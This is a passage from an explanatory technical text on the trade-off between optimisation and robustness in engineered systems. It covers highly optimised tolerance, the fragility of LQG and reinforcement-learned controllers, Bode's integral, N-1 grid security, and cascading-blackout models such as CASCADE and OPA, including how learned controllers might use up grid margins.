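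In the forest version of self-organized criticality, trees sprout at random and lightning burns connected clusters, which keeps the density near a critical value. Fire sizes follow a power law in both this forest and the designed one, but the two forests differ in almost every other way.

| | Highly optimized tolerance | Self-organised criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the layout | Optimisation against expected sparks | Random growth and burning |
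| Density and yield | High | Fairly low |
| Pattern | Compact patches, smallest where sparks are common | Irregular clusters that look alike everywhere |
| Effect of a change in where sparks land | Can be severe | Little or none |

Moving firebreaks changes the sizes of fires in an optimised forest but has little lasting effect in one that regrows at random. To limit fires there, the forester would have to slow the growth or keep clearing trees. Some researchers explain blackouts in a similar way, with rising demand in place of the falling grains in the sandpile model.

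A power law in failure records isn't enough to show which of the two explanations is right. Marković and Gros point out that other heavy-tailed distributions look much like power laws over a limited range, and that most data sets contain too few large failures to tell them apart. Carlson and Doyle considered the power law the least important feature of optimised systems. They proposed looking for sensitivity instead, because a system is probably highly optimised if small rearrangements or a change in conditions radically alter its behaviour. An engineer could apply that test to a simulated controller by removing one protective element at a time.

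The explanations also overlap. In *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*, Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle (2002) modelled a series of forests with increasing numbers of adjustable features. When density is the only adjustable feature, the best forest is at the critical point. Adding features allows more refined patterns of patches, and each addition brings new robustness trade-offs. More sensors and adjustable set points give an optimising controller this kind of design freedom.

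### How well the model fits real failures

Carlson and Doyle stressed that their forest was not a realistic model of any particular system. One flaw is obvious on very large grids. A firebreak across a grid of $N$ by $N$ sites takes up only $1/N$ of the area, about 3% when $N$ is 32 but 0.1% when it is 1,000. Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that firebreaks eventually displace almost no trees as the grid grows. A forester could then prevent nearly all losses for any distribution of sparks. Efficiency and robustness therefore conflict only where protection is expensive, as spare lines, pumps and power stations usually are.

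The continuous model also fits real fires badly. It gives a slope of $-3/2$ for the probability of a fire of at least a given size, whereas Newman and colleagues cite a measured slope of about $-1/2$. Manning and colleagues knew of no clear real-world example of the continuous model's slope. They report a better fit for a version in which a designer divides a fixed budget of protection among separate categories of events. This version has a slope of $-1/d$ in $d$ dimensions, or $-1/2$ in two, and matches data on wildfires, web file sizes and power outages. This fit depends on the data covering event sizes densely, which may require records that combine many separately optimised systems.

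The change of slope matters to a designer because, with a slope of $-1/2$, events 100 times larger are only ten times rarer, so the largest events dominate the total loss. The allocation rule still holds, since the loss from each category remains roughly proportional to $p^{-d/(d+1)}$. For $d = 2$, a category of event thought to be eight times less likely causes losses about four times larger when it happens.

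Some evidence for the trade-off also comes from outside forest models. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that general measures of robustness and performance compete in networks with linear dynamics, and that designers cannot optimise both at once.

The most direct test on infrastructure used 15 years of outages on the grid of the western United States. In *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts*, Stubna and Fowler found that the model closely matched outage sizes measured in megawatts lost, but not in customers without power. They concluded that protection cannot in general be optimal for two measures of size at once. A modified model allowing for misallocated protection fitted both measures reasonably well, but its added flexibility makes the fit a less convincing test. The mismatch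 matters when choosing a controller's objective, because a grid tuned to limit lost megawatts may still leave many households without power.

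## Why the best controller on paper can have almost no stability margin

A plant can fail far from any physical limit if the controller's corrections make deviations grow instead of shrink. Whether that happens depends on how strongly and quickly the plant responds, and the controller relies on its model for both. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed that the best possible controller for a model can become unstable when the real plant differs from that model by a tiny amount.

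### Gain margin and phase margin

Suppose a controller checks the level in a tank once a minute and tries to remove a fraction $K$ of any deviation $x$. If the tank responds $m$ times as strongly as the model predicts, the next deviation is

$$x_{t+1}=(1-mK)\,x_t+w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a new disturbance. The loop is stable if old deviations die out, which they do when $1-mK$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. With $K=1$ and a correct model ($m=1$), the controller removes the whole deviation in one step. At $m=1.5$ it overshoots by half, then by a quarter in the other direction, and soon settles. At $m=2.1$ each swing is 10% larger than the last, until the tank overflows or a protective device stops the pump.

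The gain margin is the range of $m$ over which the loop stays stable, here from 0 to 2. The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the loop unstable, measured in degrees, with 360° being one full cycle of oscillation. For an oscillation that repeats every 12 minutes, a phase margin of 60° allows an extra delay of two minutes.

These stability margins are separate from the distance to a pressure or temperature limit, so a reactor at half its permitted pressure can have almost none.

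A plant's gain changes as valves wear and deposits build up. On a power grid, the gain also depends on how much inertia the running power stations provide. With the lower minimum inertia that NESO proposed, the same power shortfall would make the frequency fall about 18% faster. A frequency-control loop that could tolerate only a 10% rise in gain would then become unstable.

### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

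Doyle studied a standard problem known by the initials LQG. The plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) and the cost is quadratic:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t$$

$$J=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{N}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\right)$$

As before, $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input, $y$ the measurement, $w$ the plant noise and $v$ the sensor noise. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for deviations and $R$ the penalty for control effort.

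If sensors measure the whole state, the optimal controller multiplies it by a fixed matrix, $u_t=-Kx_t$. This linear-quadratic regulator has generous margins. According to Ursu and Toader, the gain can fall by half or rise without limit without the loop losing stability, and the phase margin is at least 60°. Postlethwaite (2000) wrote in an email that a controller working in time steps approaches these figures as the steps get shorter. In the tank example, with equal penalties for deviation and effort, the optimal $K$ is 0.618 and the loop is stable up to $m=3.24$.

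Sensors usually measure only part of the state, so the controller has to estimate the rest. The optimal estimator is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=A\hat x_t+Bu_t+L\,(y_t-C\hat x_t),\qquad u_t=-K\hat x_t$$

The matrix $K$ is the same as with full measurement, and $L$ determines how strongly the filter reacts when a measurement differs from its prediction. The regulator has guaranteed stability margins on its own, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that combining it with the estimator leaves no guaranteed margins, even though each is optimal.

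### Doyle's counterexample

The proof needs only two states:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

In the long run, an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of at least 2.7 every second. The same disturbance $w$ hits both states. The cost includes a penalty $q$ on the square of $x_1+x_2$, and $\sigma$ is the intensity of the disturbance. The optimal regulator and filter each reduce to one number:

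$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

The model assumes that $m=1$. For other values, the loop can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}$$

As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, so do $f$ and $d$, and both ends of the range approach 1. With $q=\sigma=1{,}000$, the upper limit is about 1.0009. Even when $q$ and $\sigma$ are close to zero, the loop cannot tolerate a rise of more than 6.25%.

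The margin is small because the filter uses the model to predict the effect of each correction. An error in $m$ makes that prediction wrong, and the regulator and filter then multiply the error by $df$, which is more than 1,100 when $q=\sigma=1{,}000$. Doyle noted that engineers often lowered the penalty on control effort or assumed more noise in the hope of making a design less sensitive, but in this example both changes make it more fragile.

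A simple controller can give the same plant a larger stability margin. It responds to $y$ and its rate of change, with gains of 9 and 6 and a noise filter of 0.01 seconds, and keeps the plant stable for any $m$ above 0.34. Its $J$ is higher than the LQG controller's because it reacts more to sensor noise, so an optimiser that compares the two on $J$ alone will choose the LQG controller, despite its smaller margin.

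### Reinforcement learning finds a similar controller

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when its reward is the negative of this cost. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested it in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of Doyle's plant with 0.1-second time steps. Their policy had four adjustable numbers and no built-in model. The search started from 30,000 random policies and improved each one in 100 steps.

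| Controller | Cost | Gains at which the loop is stable | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Best policy found | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

A 0.07% rise in the plant's gain is enough to destabilise the optimal loop. The loop's phase margin is about 0.07°, which is a delay of about 0.2 milliseconds for an oscillation that repeats every second.

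The learned policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost but could tolerate a rise of only 1.1%. Insufficient or noisy training data cannot explain this, because Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. They point out that such a policy could work in a simulator but fail on the real machine, or work on one machine but fail on another of the same design because of small manufacturing differences.

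Their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows that reward is a poor guide to stability. Here they measured the disk margin, which allows gain and phase to change at the same time. A disk margin of 1.31 means that the gain alone can rise by 31% or fall to 1/1.31 of its original value. The LQG optimum had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 training runs, the best policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. An engineer who looked only at the costs could not have told whether a policy would tolerate a 1% gain error or a 31% one.

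### Training on a plant that varies

Venkataraman and Seiler propose to remedy this by varying the plant during training. In each run, the program multiplies the control input by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a random number between $-b$ and $b$. With $b=0.1$, the best policy in the table above would be unstable in about three runs out of four, and the resulting losses would push the search towards other policies.

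The experiments used values of $b$ up to 0.4, with 20 training runs at each value for Doyle's plant and 25 for the aircraft. In both examples the disk margin rose with $b$, and so did the cost. An engineer can therefore use $b$ to choose how much performance to give up for stability.

Adding random disturbances in training is a poor substitute for varying how the plant responds to control. On Doyle's plant, stronger disturbances made the margins smaller because they left that response unchanged. Similarly, training a controller on a simulated power grid with random changes in demand may do little to prepare it for errors in the grid model.

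An experiment on real equipment supports including a stability margin in the training objective. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) trained controllers in simulation to balance a small motor-driven pendulum. One method maximised only the reward. The others also maximised either the gain margin (how far the control action can weaken before the pendulum falls) or the delay margin (the longest measurement delay the loop can tolerate). Each method produced five controllers, and each controller had five attempts on the real pendulum in each condition. The table shows the share of attempts that failed.

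| Training objective | Standard | Motor noise | Sensor noise | 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Reward and gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The controllers trained for reward alone usually lost control of the pendulum within about a second. Those trained for gain margin also earned more reward on the real machine, which differed from the model.

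Turchetta and colleagues then trained two controllers directly on the hardware, one for reward alone and one for both reward and gain margin. The reward-only controller failed abruptly as weight was added. It balanced the pendulum in all five attempts with an extra 5 grams and in none with an extra 9. The other controller succeeded in every attempt, even with 10 extra grams and a pendulum 8 centimetres longer. However, it earned less reward than the reward-only controller when the researchers combined 5 extra grams with motor and sensor noise.

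Tests like these can't cover every possible change in the plant. A certificate is stronger evidence because it mathematically proves that the loop is stable for a whole set of plants. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) builds one into training. After each learning step, the training program checks whether it can prove that the network has the required disk margin. If it can't, it replaces the network with a similar one that passes.

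A simulated test used a cart carrying a flexible rod and required certified controllers to have a gain margin of at least 3 decibels, or about 40%, and a phase margin of at least 20°. Out of a maximum reward of 4,000, unconstrained networks earned about 3,000, the certified network about 2,250 and a linear controller with the same certified margin about 1,500. Certification therefore reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the certified network still earned about 50% more than the linear controller. The proof covers a simplified model in which the rod is rigid, so it holds for the flexible rod only if the bending falls within the modeling errors the proof allows.

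### What feedback cannot avoid: Bode's integral

Some of the conflict between performance and robustness is present in every feedback loop. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the size of a disturbance's effect with control, divided by its size without control, at frequency $\omega$. Values below 1 mean that the controller suppresses the disturbance, and values above 1 mean that it makes the disturbance worse. For a linear loop whose response dies away fast enough at high frequencies, the engineer Hendrik Bode's integral theorem gives

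$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_k p_k$$

The numbers $p_k$ are the rates at which the plant's unstable modes grow without control. For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. An unstable plant needs even more amplification. The control engineer Gunter Stein made this limit the subject of the first Bode Prize lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (1989).

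The theorem also limits the stability margin. If the largest value of $|S|$ is $M$, the loop is certain to stay stable for gains between $M/(M+1)$ and $M/(M-1)$. Suppose an engineer wants to reduce slow disturbances, up to 1 radian per second (one cycle in about six seconds), to a tenth of their size, and the equipment can respond only up to some higher frequency. The table shows the smallest possible $M$, which the engineer achieves by spreading the amplification evenly between those two frequencies.

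| Plant | Equipment responds up to | Smallest possible $M$ | Guaranteed gain range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 10 rad/s | 1.3 | 0.56 to 4.4 |
| Stable | 2 rad/s | 10 | 0.91 to 1.11 |
| Doyle's | 10 rad/s | 2.6 | 0.72 to 1.6 |
| Doyle's | 2 rad/s | 5,400 | 0.9998 to 1.0002 |

With fast equipment, even Doyle's plant can have reasonable margins. With slow equipment and an ambitious target, a stable plant can have poor ones.

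The theorem adds a caveat to the earlier back-off example, in which better control halved the variation and the owner moved the set point closer to the limit. If the variation is mostly slow, the improved controller amplifies some faster disturbances. These disturbances hardly affect the average while they are rare, but the plant now has less room to absorb them.

### The price of robustness

Worst-case control, or H-infinity control, replaces the average in the LQG objective with the value under the most damaging disturbance of a given total size. For the tank, the LQG objective is the average of $x^2+u^2$ under random disturbances, where $u=-Kx$ is the correction. The worst-case objective is the largest possible ratio of total $x^2+u^2$ to total $w^2$, where $w$ is the disturbance.

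| $K$ | Ordinary cost | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (best average) | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.725 | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| 1 (best worst case) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving from the best average to $K=0.725$ raises the ordinary cost by 2% and cuts the worst-case ratio by 20%. Going all the way to $K=1$ raises the ordinary cost by 24%. As in the forest model, the first part of the protection adds little to the ordinary cost.

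Designing a controller to withstand disturbances does not automatically protect it against errors in the model. The tank's loop is stable up to $m=3.24$ at $K=0.618$, but only up to $m=2$ at $K=1$. A designer who is unsure of the plant's gain has to include that uncertainty explicitly in the worst-case problem.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, worked out how this price depends on the plant. Their controllers face random noise together with an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance it can afford. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the adversary's penalty for using disturbances, so a smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger adversary and a more cautious controller. When the controller can measure the whole state, the extra cost in ordinary conditions lies between two bounds, which for large $\gamma$ have the form

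$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\;\le\;\text{extra cost}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\nu\,\gamma^4}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on other properties of the plant. The number $\nu$ measures controllability, meaning how well the inputs can move the state in the direction hardest to influence. The number $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances can move the state in the most exposed direction when the ordinary optimal controller is running. Robustness therefore sacrifices little performance where the actuators can strongly influence every part of the plant, and more where disturbances have a strong effect. Doubling $\gamma$ divides both bounds by 16.

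For state estimation, the counterpart of controllability is observability, which is how much the sensors reveal about the parts of the state they don't measure directly. In simulations of a simple two-state system, poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off worse than either did alone. The same pattern appeared in a simulation where the controller used a camera to balance a pole. The lower the point on the pole that the camera watched, the more ordinary performance the controller had to give up for robustness.

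The bounds are more useful for ranking plants than for estimating how much performance robustness sacrifices. In a test on a system with a single state, the lower bound stayed close to the true performance loss, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. The bounds also imply that a utility that adds a pressure sensor or a faster valve may be able to get the same robustness while losing less efficiency.

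### Fragile plants need more data

A learned controller also has to deal with errors in what it has learned. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a limit that applies to any algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller. With one unknown parameter and $N$ recorded runs, the expected extra cost in the worst case near the true plant is at least

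$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{H}{I\,N}$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the parameter is wrong, and $I$ is the information about it in each run. Giving the algorithm a longer history of measurements does not remove the limit.

In an example modelled on Doyle's, the unknown parameter is the plant's gain. A number $\sigma$ sets both the penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, $H$ grows like $2{,}048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$, while $I$ settles at a constant value if the data come from a fixed stabilising controller. If $\sigma$ is 100 times smaller, the algorithm needs 1,000 times as many runs to keep the limit at the same level. Precise sensors and a small penalty on control effort therefore make the optimal controller harder to learn here, even though both look like advantages.

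The formula holds only when there is enough data. With less, a fixed robust controller that does not use the data can be better than a learned one. Lee and colleagues (2026) also recommend designing experiments to reveal the parameters that matter most for control. For an infrastructure operator, a short test that deliberately varies the inputs may therefore be more useful than years of routine records, because operating conditions hardly change in a well-run plant.

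### Which plants are at risk

Doyle's result means that an engineer has to check an optimal controller's margins rather than assume they are good, though it doesn't imply that most optimal controllers are fragile. The MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) lecture notes warn that an LQG design may work at a plant gain of 1 and fail at 0.9 or 1.1. They advise students to use the time that the automatic method saves to verify the result.

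Doyle's plant is also extreme. Stein (2003) wrote that most dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable plants that diverge too fast for a person to control. But many infrastructure systems, such as water tanks and cooling systems, usually stay within a safe range for minutes without correction, and ordinary feedback loops have already stabilised them before a supervisory controller chooses a set point. A learned controller like Google's, which changes cooling set points every five minutes, is unlikely to depend on knowing the plant's gain to within 1%.

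A controller that uses an estimator can still have large stability margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) adds a disturbance estimator to a linear-quadratic regulator for an aircraft. At the control inputs, the regulator's full guarantee still holds, so the gain can fall to half its normal value or rise without limit, and the phase margin is 60°. The estimator limits how far the gain of the yaw-rate measurement can rise, but the limit is 32 decibels, or about 40 times the normal value.

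Venkataraman and Seiler note that LQG controllers can have very small stability margins even on plants that are stable without control. Long delays and lightly damped oscillations make such margins more likely, and power grids can have both.

*Nonlinear Feedback Linearization and LQG/LTR Control* (2025) simulates a generator connected to a large grid. Its controller uses loop transfer recovery, which adjusts the Kalman filter to restore the regulator's margins. A tuning parameter sets the strength of the adjustment. At large values, the margins approached zero and the loop became unstable, so the paper uses a moderate value as a compromise between robustness and disturbance suppression. An engineer who raised the parameter for safety without recalculating the margins would have made the generator less stable.

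A controller's margins can be measured without access to its internal workings. Turchetta and colleagues multiplied the controller's output by a factor, or delayed its measurements, and searched for the point where the pendulum fell. A utility can run the same test on a learned controller in a simulator before installation, and repeat it whenever someone retrains the controller or changes the plant. Unlike a run-time safety filter, which blocks individual actions, this test can reveal that a controller is fragile before it has produced a faulty action.

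## How failures spread when spare capacity is used up

A power grid can collapse even when every control loop is stable and every line is below its limit. In a cascade, each failure adds load to the next component or disturbs it until it fails too. How far the cascade spreads depends largely on the surviving components' spare capacity.

### Three lines and one fault

Suppose a city gets all its power through three identical lines, A, B and C. Each can carry 100 MW, and a relay disconnects any line that exceeds this. The lines in service share the load equally. A tree branch then touches line A, which trips.

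| Total flow | Load on each line before | Load on B and C after A trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | Full supply |
| 200 MW | 67 MW | 100 MW | Full supply, no margin left |
| 210 MW | 70 MW | 105 MW | B and C trip, and the city loses all power |

Raising the flow from 200 to 210 MW delivers 5% more power on a normal day, but a fault that was harmless at 200 MW now causes the loss of all 210 MW. Cutting 10 MW of demand after line A trips would save the other 200 MW, provided the cut happens before the relays disconnect lines B and C.

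In a real network, power divides according to the electrical properties of the lines, so the next overload may be far from the first fault. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) explains that heavy loading makes cascades worse because each line that trips shifts more power onto the others, the others have less room for it, and operators have fewer options. Power stations can also disconnect in a cascade. Investigators of the 2025 Iberian blackout examined such disconnections, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026).

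### The N-1 rule and what it leaves out

Grid operators protect against single failures with the N-1 rule, where N is the number of components in service. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires the equipment that remains after a failure to be able to handle the new situation without breaching security limits. The three-line grid meets this rule up to 200 MW. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, after a failure the operator must act to restore compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable". In the example, that means repairing line A or cutting the flow to 100 MW, which B or C could carry alone.

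The rule does not always require idle capacity, because *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* applies the limits after the operator has taken remedial action. The three-line grid could carry 210 MW if a power station inside the city could reliably supply 10 MW before the relays on B and C acted. Faster control can replace spare capacity in this way, but the grid then depends on the control working.

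The N-1 rule does not limit the loss if a second component fails before operators have adjusted to the first failure. Two failures so close together would be very rare if failures were independent, but bad weather can affect many lines at once. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* that bad weather significantly raises outage rates and interacts with cascading.

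Operators also cannot check every combination of failures. One model of the western United States grid has 17,544 lines, which form about 154 million possible pairs. A computer that simulated 1,000 cases a second could check every pair in two days, but would need more than a trillion years to check every combination of six lines. In Discover's *Averting the Blackout of the Century*, Dobson also says there are too many combinations to check for blackouts that involve half a dozen or more failures.

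A check also works only if its computer model covers the right equipment. *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), by the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, describes a blackout in the Balkans that began on a grid its operators had judged N-1 secure. At 12:09 a 400 kV line in Montenegro short-circuited through vegetation and tripped. After that, losing a line between Albania and Greece would overload others, but the automatic checks, run every 15 minutes, did not show this. The operators' systems did not cover enough of the neighbouring grids, and some lists of possible failures left out important lines abroad.

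The line between Albania and Greece tripped 12 minutes after the first line, also because of vegetation. Relays then disconnected three more lines within 31.5 seconds, at overloads of about 20 to 30%. Voltage collapsed across the region. Transformers that automatically support local customers' voltage made the collapse worse by drawing more power from the high-voltage grid. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all its demand, Albania 97%, Montenegro 72% and Croatia 26%.

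The two short circuits, which ENTSO-E calls independent, may not have been fully independent. Both lines had overgrown vegetation near them, and heatwaves that month had raised demand for air conditioning across the region. ENTSO-E recommended better control of vegetation, wider monitoring of neighbouring grids and relay delays long enough for staff to reduce an overload.

### How loading affects the size of a cascade

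Dobson and colleagues use a simple model called CASCADE to show how the danger grows with loading. It has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. Their initial loads are random, spread evenly between a minimum and 1. Each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every component.

If the average load is $L$, the loads cover a range of $2(1-L)$. The share of components close enough to the limit for one extra failure to push them over is then $0.0004/[2(1-L)]$. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the average number of further failures that each failure causes:

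$$\lambda=\frac{0.2}{1-L}$$

Halving the average margin, $1-L$, doubles $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average of about $1/(1-\lambda)$ failures for each initial one.

| Average loading | $\lambda$ | Average failures per initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 79% | 0.95 | 21 |

Going from 60% to 70% adds only one failure to the average cascade, which an owner might accept for the extra throughput, but going from 75% to 79% adds sixteen. At 80% the model reaches a critical point, where cascade sizes follow a power law over a wide range. At 90%, the initial disturbance has an 80% chance of making all 1,000 components fail.

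More detailed simulations also show critical points. In a realistic 1,000-node model of a European grid, the average blackout size rose sharply above a certain loading. The change was more gradual in a 179-node model of the western United States, so operators may not be able to rely on a clear threshold. Dobson and colleagues suggest adding a limit on cascade risk to the existing operating limits for heat, voltage and stability. They are also developing ways to estimate $\lambda$ from failure records, which would let operators see how close a grid is to the critical point before a large blackout.

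### The OPA model: a grid that grows and gets repaired

CASCADE describes a fixed system, but real grids change in response to demand and past failures. The OPA model (named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska) includes both fast cascades and these slower changes.

On each simulated day, some lines may fail at random. The program recalculates the flows and adjusts power stations to meet demand, cutting off customers only if it has to. Each overloaded line then has a set probability of failing. The program repeats the calculation until no more lines fail, and counts the demand it could not meet as the size of the blackout.

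Between cascades, demand grows by about 2% a year. After a blackout, the program slightly raises the limits of the lines involved, as engineers would by repairing and upgrading them. It adds generating capacity when the reserve becomes too small.

When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and prompt few upgrades, so growing demand gradually uses up that capacity. Blackouts then become more frequent, and the resulting upgrades restore some of it. In a model run that Dobson and colleagues report, average line loading settled at about 70% of capacity, although no rule in the model set that figure. When upgrades to lines and power stations were suitably coordinated, the simulated blackout sizes followed a power law similar to the one in North American records.

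### Margin, extra lines and more reliable parts

In *The Impact of Various Upgrade Strategies* (2004), David Newman, Carreras and colleagues used OPA to compare ways of strengthening a grid, mainly on a standard test network of 118 nodes. (The forest-fire study is by a different Newman.) They measured the effect of each change after the grid had settled into its new long-term balance. This long-term effect can differ from the effect on the day of the upgrade.

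| Change | Effect on large blackouts |
|---|---|
| Margin raised from 0 to 20% | The largest became up to five times rarer |
| Margin raised further | Little additional effect |
| Lines doubled around power stations | Somewhat fewer |
| All lines doubled | Almost 30% fewer |
| All lines tripled | Little additional effect |

The first 20% of margin also more than halved both the frequency of blackouts and the number of line failures per blackout. The team concluded that a margin of 20 to 30% was close to the best balance of robustness and economy in this model. That range is not a target for real grids, because OPA ignores voltage collapse and many other ways failures spread, and the team described its work as an initial survey.

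The margin in these simulations is the gap between a line's hard limit and the load above which it may fail. With a 20% margin, a line may fail once it reaches 80% of its limit, and the failure triggers an upgrade. A more reliable line doesn't fail until its load is close to the limit, so its upgrade comes later and the whole network runs nearer to capacity. Large blackouts therefore became more likely as the lines became more reliable.

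This finding is the reverse of the margin result, so it is not separate evidence. It also depends on what "reliable" means. In earlier simulations, when the team lowered the probability that an overloaded line would fail without changing the load at which the risk began, large blackouts became rarer and small ones more common. An engineer therefore cannot predict the effect on the grid just from a manufacturer's claim that a component is more reliable. The engineer also needs to know whether the owner will use the improvement to load the component more heavily.

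### Why preventing small blackouts can cause larger ones

Dobson and colleagues describe an OPA experiment on the 118-node network in which overloaded lines could not fail while fewer than ten were overloaded. This rule represented operators who had become better at handling minor overloads. Small cascades became rarer, as intended, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, large cascades were more frequent than before.

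In the model, small blackouts help by leading engineers to reinforce the lines that failed. Without these blackouts, demand keeps rising on lines that nobody has upgraded, and an overload too large for operators to contain then hits a grid with little spare capacity. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a fire that escapes control becomes huge.

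In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues likewise found that efforts to prevent small blackouts can sometimes make large ones more frequent. In other cases, protection may make blackouts of every size rarer without changing the ratio of large to small. An operator should therefore track large and small failures separately, because the total could fall while the risk of the worst ones grows.

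Automated demand control had a better outcome in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020), which added sudden bursts of demand to a simulated OPA grid with 400 nodes. Smart devices postponed the bursts when total demand was high and released them at random times once it had dropped. For small bursts, this kept blackouts about as frequent as on a grid without bursts. Blackouts that overloaded only one or two lines disappeared, and the largest blackouts did not become more likely.

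The control worked because it moved demand to hours when the grid had spare capacity. It was less effective with larger bursts. Blackouts were then still less frequent than without control, but more frequent than on a grid without bursts, and many occurred at night or in the early morning, when the postponed demand returned.

Carreras and colleagues also cite an earlier study of appliances that switch off when grid frequency moves outside a set range. When each appliance acted on its own measurement, they reduced small and medium frequency swings but made large ones more likely, because many postponed tasks could restart at about the same time. Letting the appliances communicate and take opposite actions almost eliminated the large swings. The danger of suppressing small disturbances therefore depends on whether the control removes the stress or postpones it.

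### How new capacity gets used up

Demand growth can use up a margin without anyone deciding to give it up. At 2% a year, a flow of 180 MW on the three-line grid would pass the safe limit of 200 MW in less than six years. A fourth line would raise the limit to 300 MW, and growth would use up that gain in about 20 more years.

Economic pressure can speed this up. Newman, Carreras and colleagues warn that a spare parallel line will attract extra traffic until both lines are full, which can leave the system more vulnerable than before. Woods calls the general pattern the "law of stretched systems", in which people soon use any improvement to make a system work harder, until it is at capacity again.

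The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar drift in 1997. Managers try to avoid financial failure, and workers try to avoid an unmanageable workload. Both pressures move daily practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Costs and workload are visible every day, but people may not find the safety boundary until they cross it.

AI could speed up this drift by increasing the capacity that operators can use. Suppose a learned model correctly estimates that, in cool and windy weather, each of the three lines can carry 110 MW instead of 100. The N-1 limit for the total flow rises from 200 to 220 MW. If the owner keeps the flow at 200 MW, lines B and C will each have 10 MW to spare after line A trips. If the owner sells the extra 20 MW, the grid still meets the N-1 rule but has no margin for error. If the model then overestimates the lines' capacity by 5%, the loss of line A could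 overload and trip the other two.

The learned grid controllers in the competitions described earlier are good at relieving minor overloads, as the operators in the OPA experiment did. If utilities reinforce lines only after failures, a controller that prevents most small failures could delay reinforcement until the grid faces an overload it can't handle. The OPA studies did not include learned controllers, so both applications to AI are inferences.

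Utilities can break this link by responding to stress before anything fails. In the 2004 simulations, upgrading heavily loaded lines at the end of each day worked about as well as upgrading lines after they had failed. A utility could therefore log every overload that its controller relieves and consider reinforcing lines that often need relief. It could also set a fixed margin that the controller may not use, though it would have to resist reducing that margin after several quiet years.

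*Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) proposed assessing the N-1 rule by its effect on cascades as a grid evolves over many years. A utility could test an AI controller the same way before adopting it. Most tests of learned controllers simulate only weeks of operation on a fixed grid, which is too short to show whether the owner would use up the margin the controller creates.

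### What the blackout records can prove

OPA's developers explain the size of blackouts by self-organised criticality, in which demand growth and upgrades push the grid towards its critical point. Weron and Simonsen questioned this in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*. They used the same North American database but extended the analysis to 2002, where the original had covered 1984 to 1998, which gave them 646 blackouts in total.

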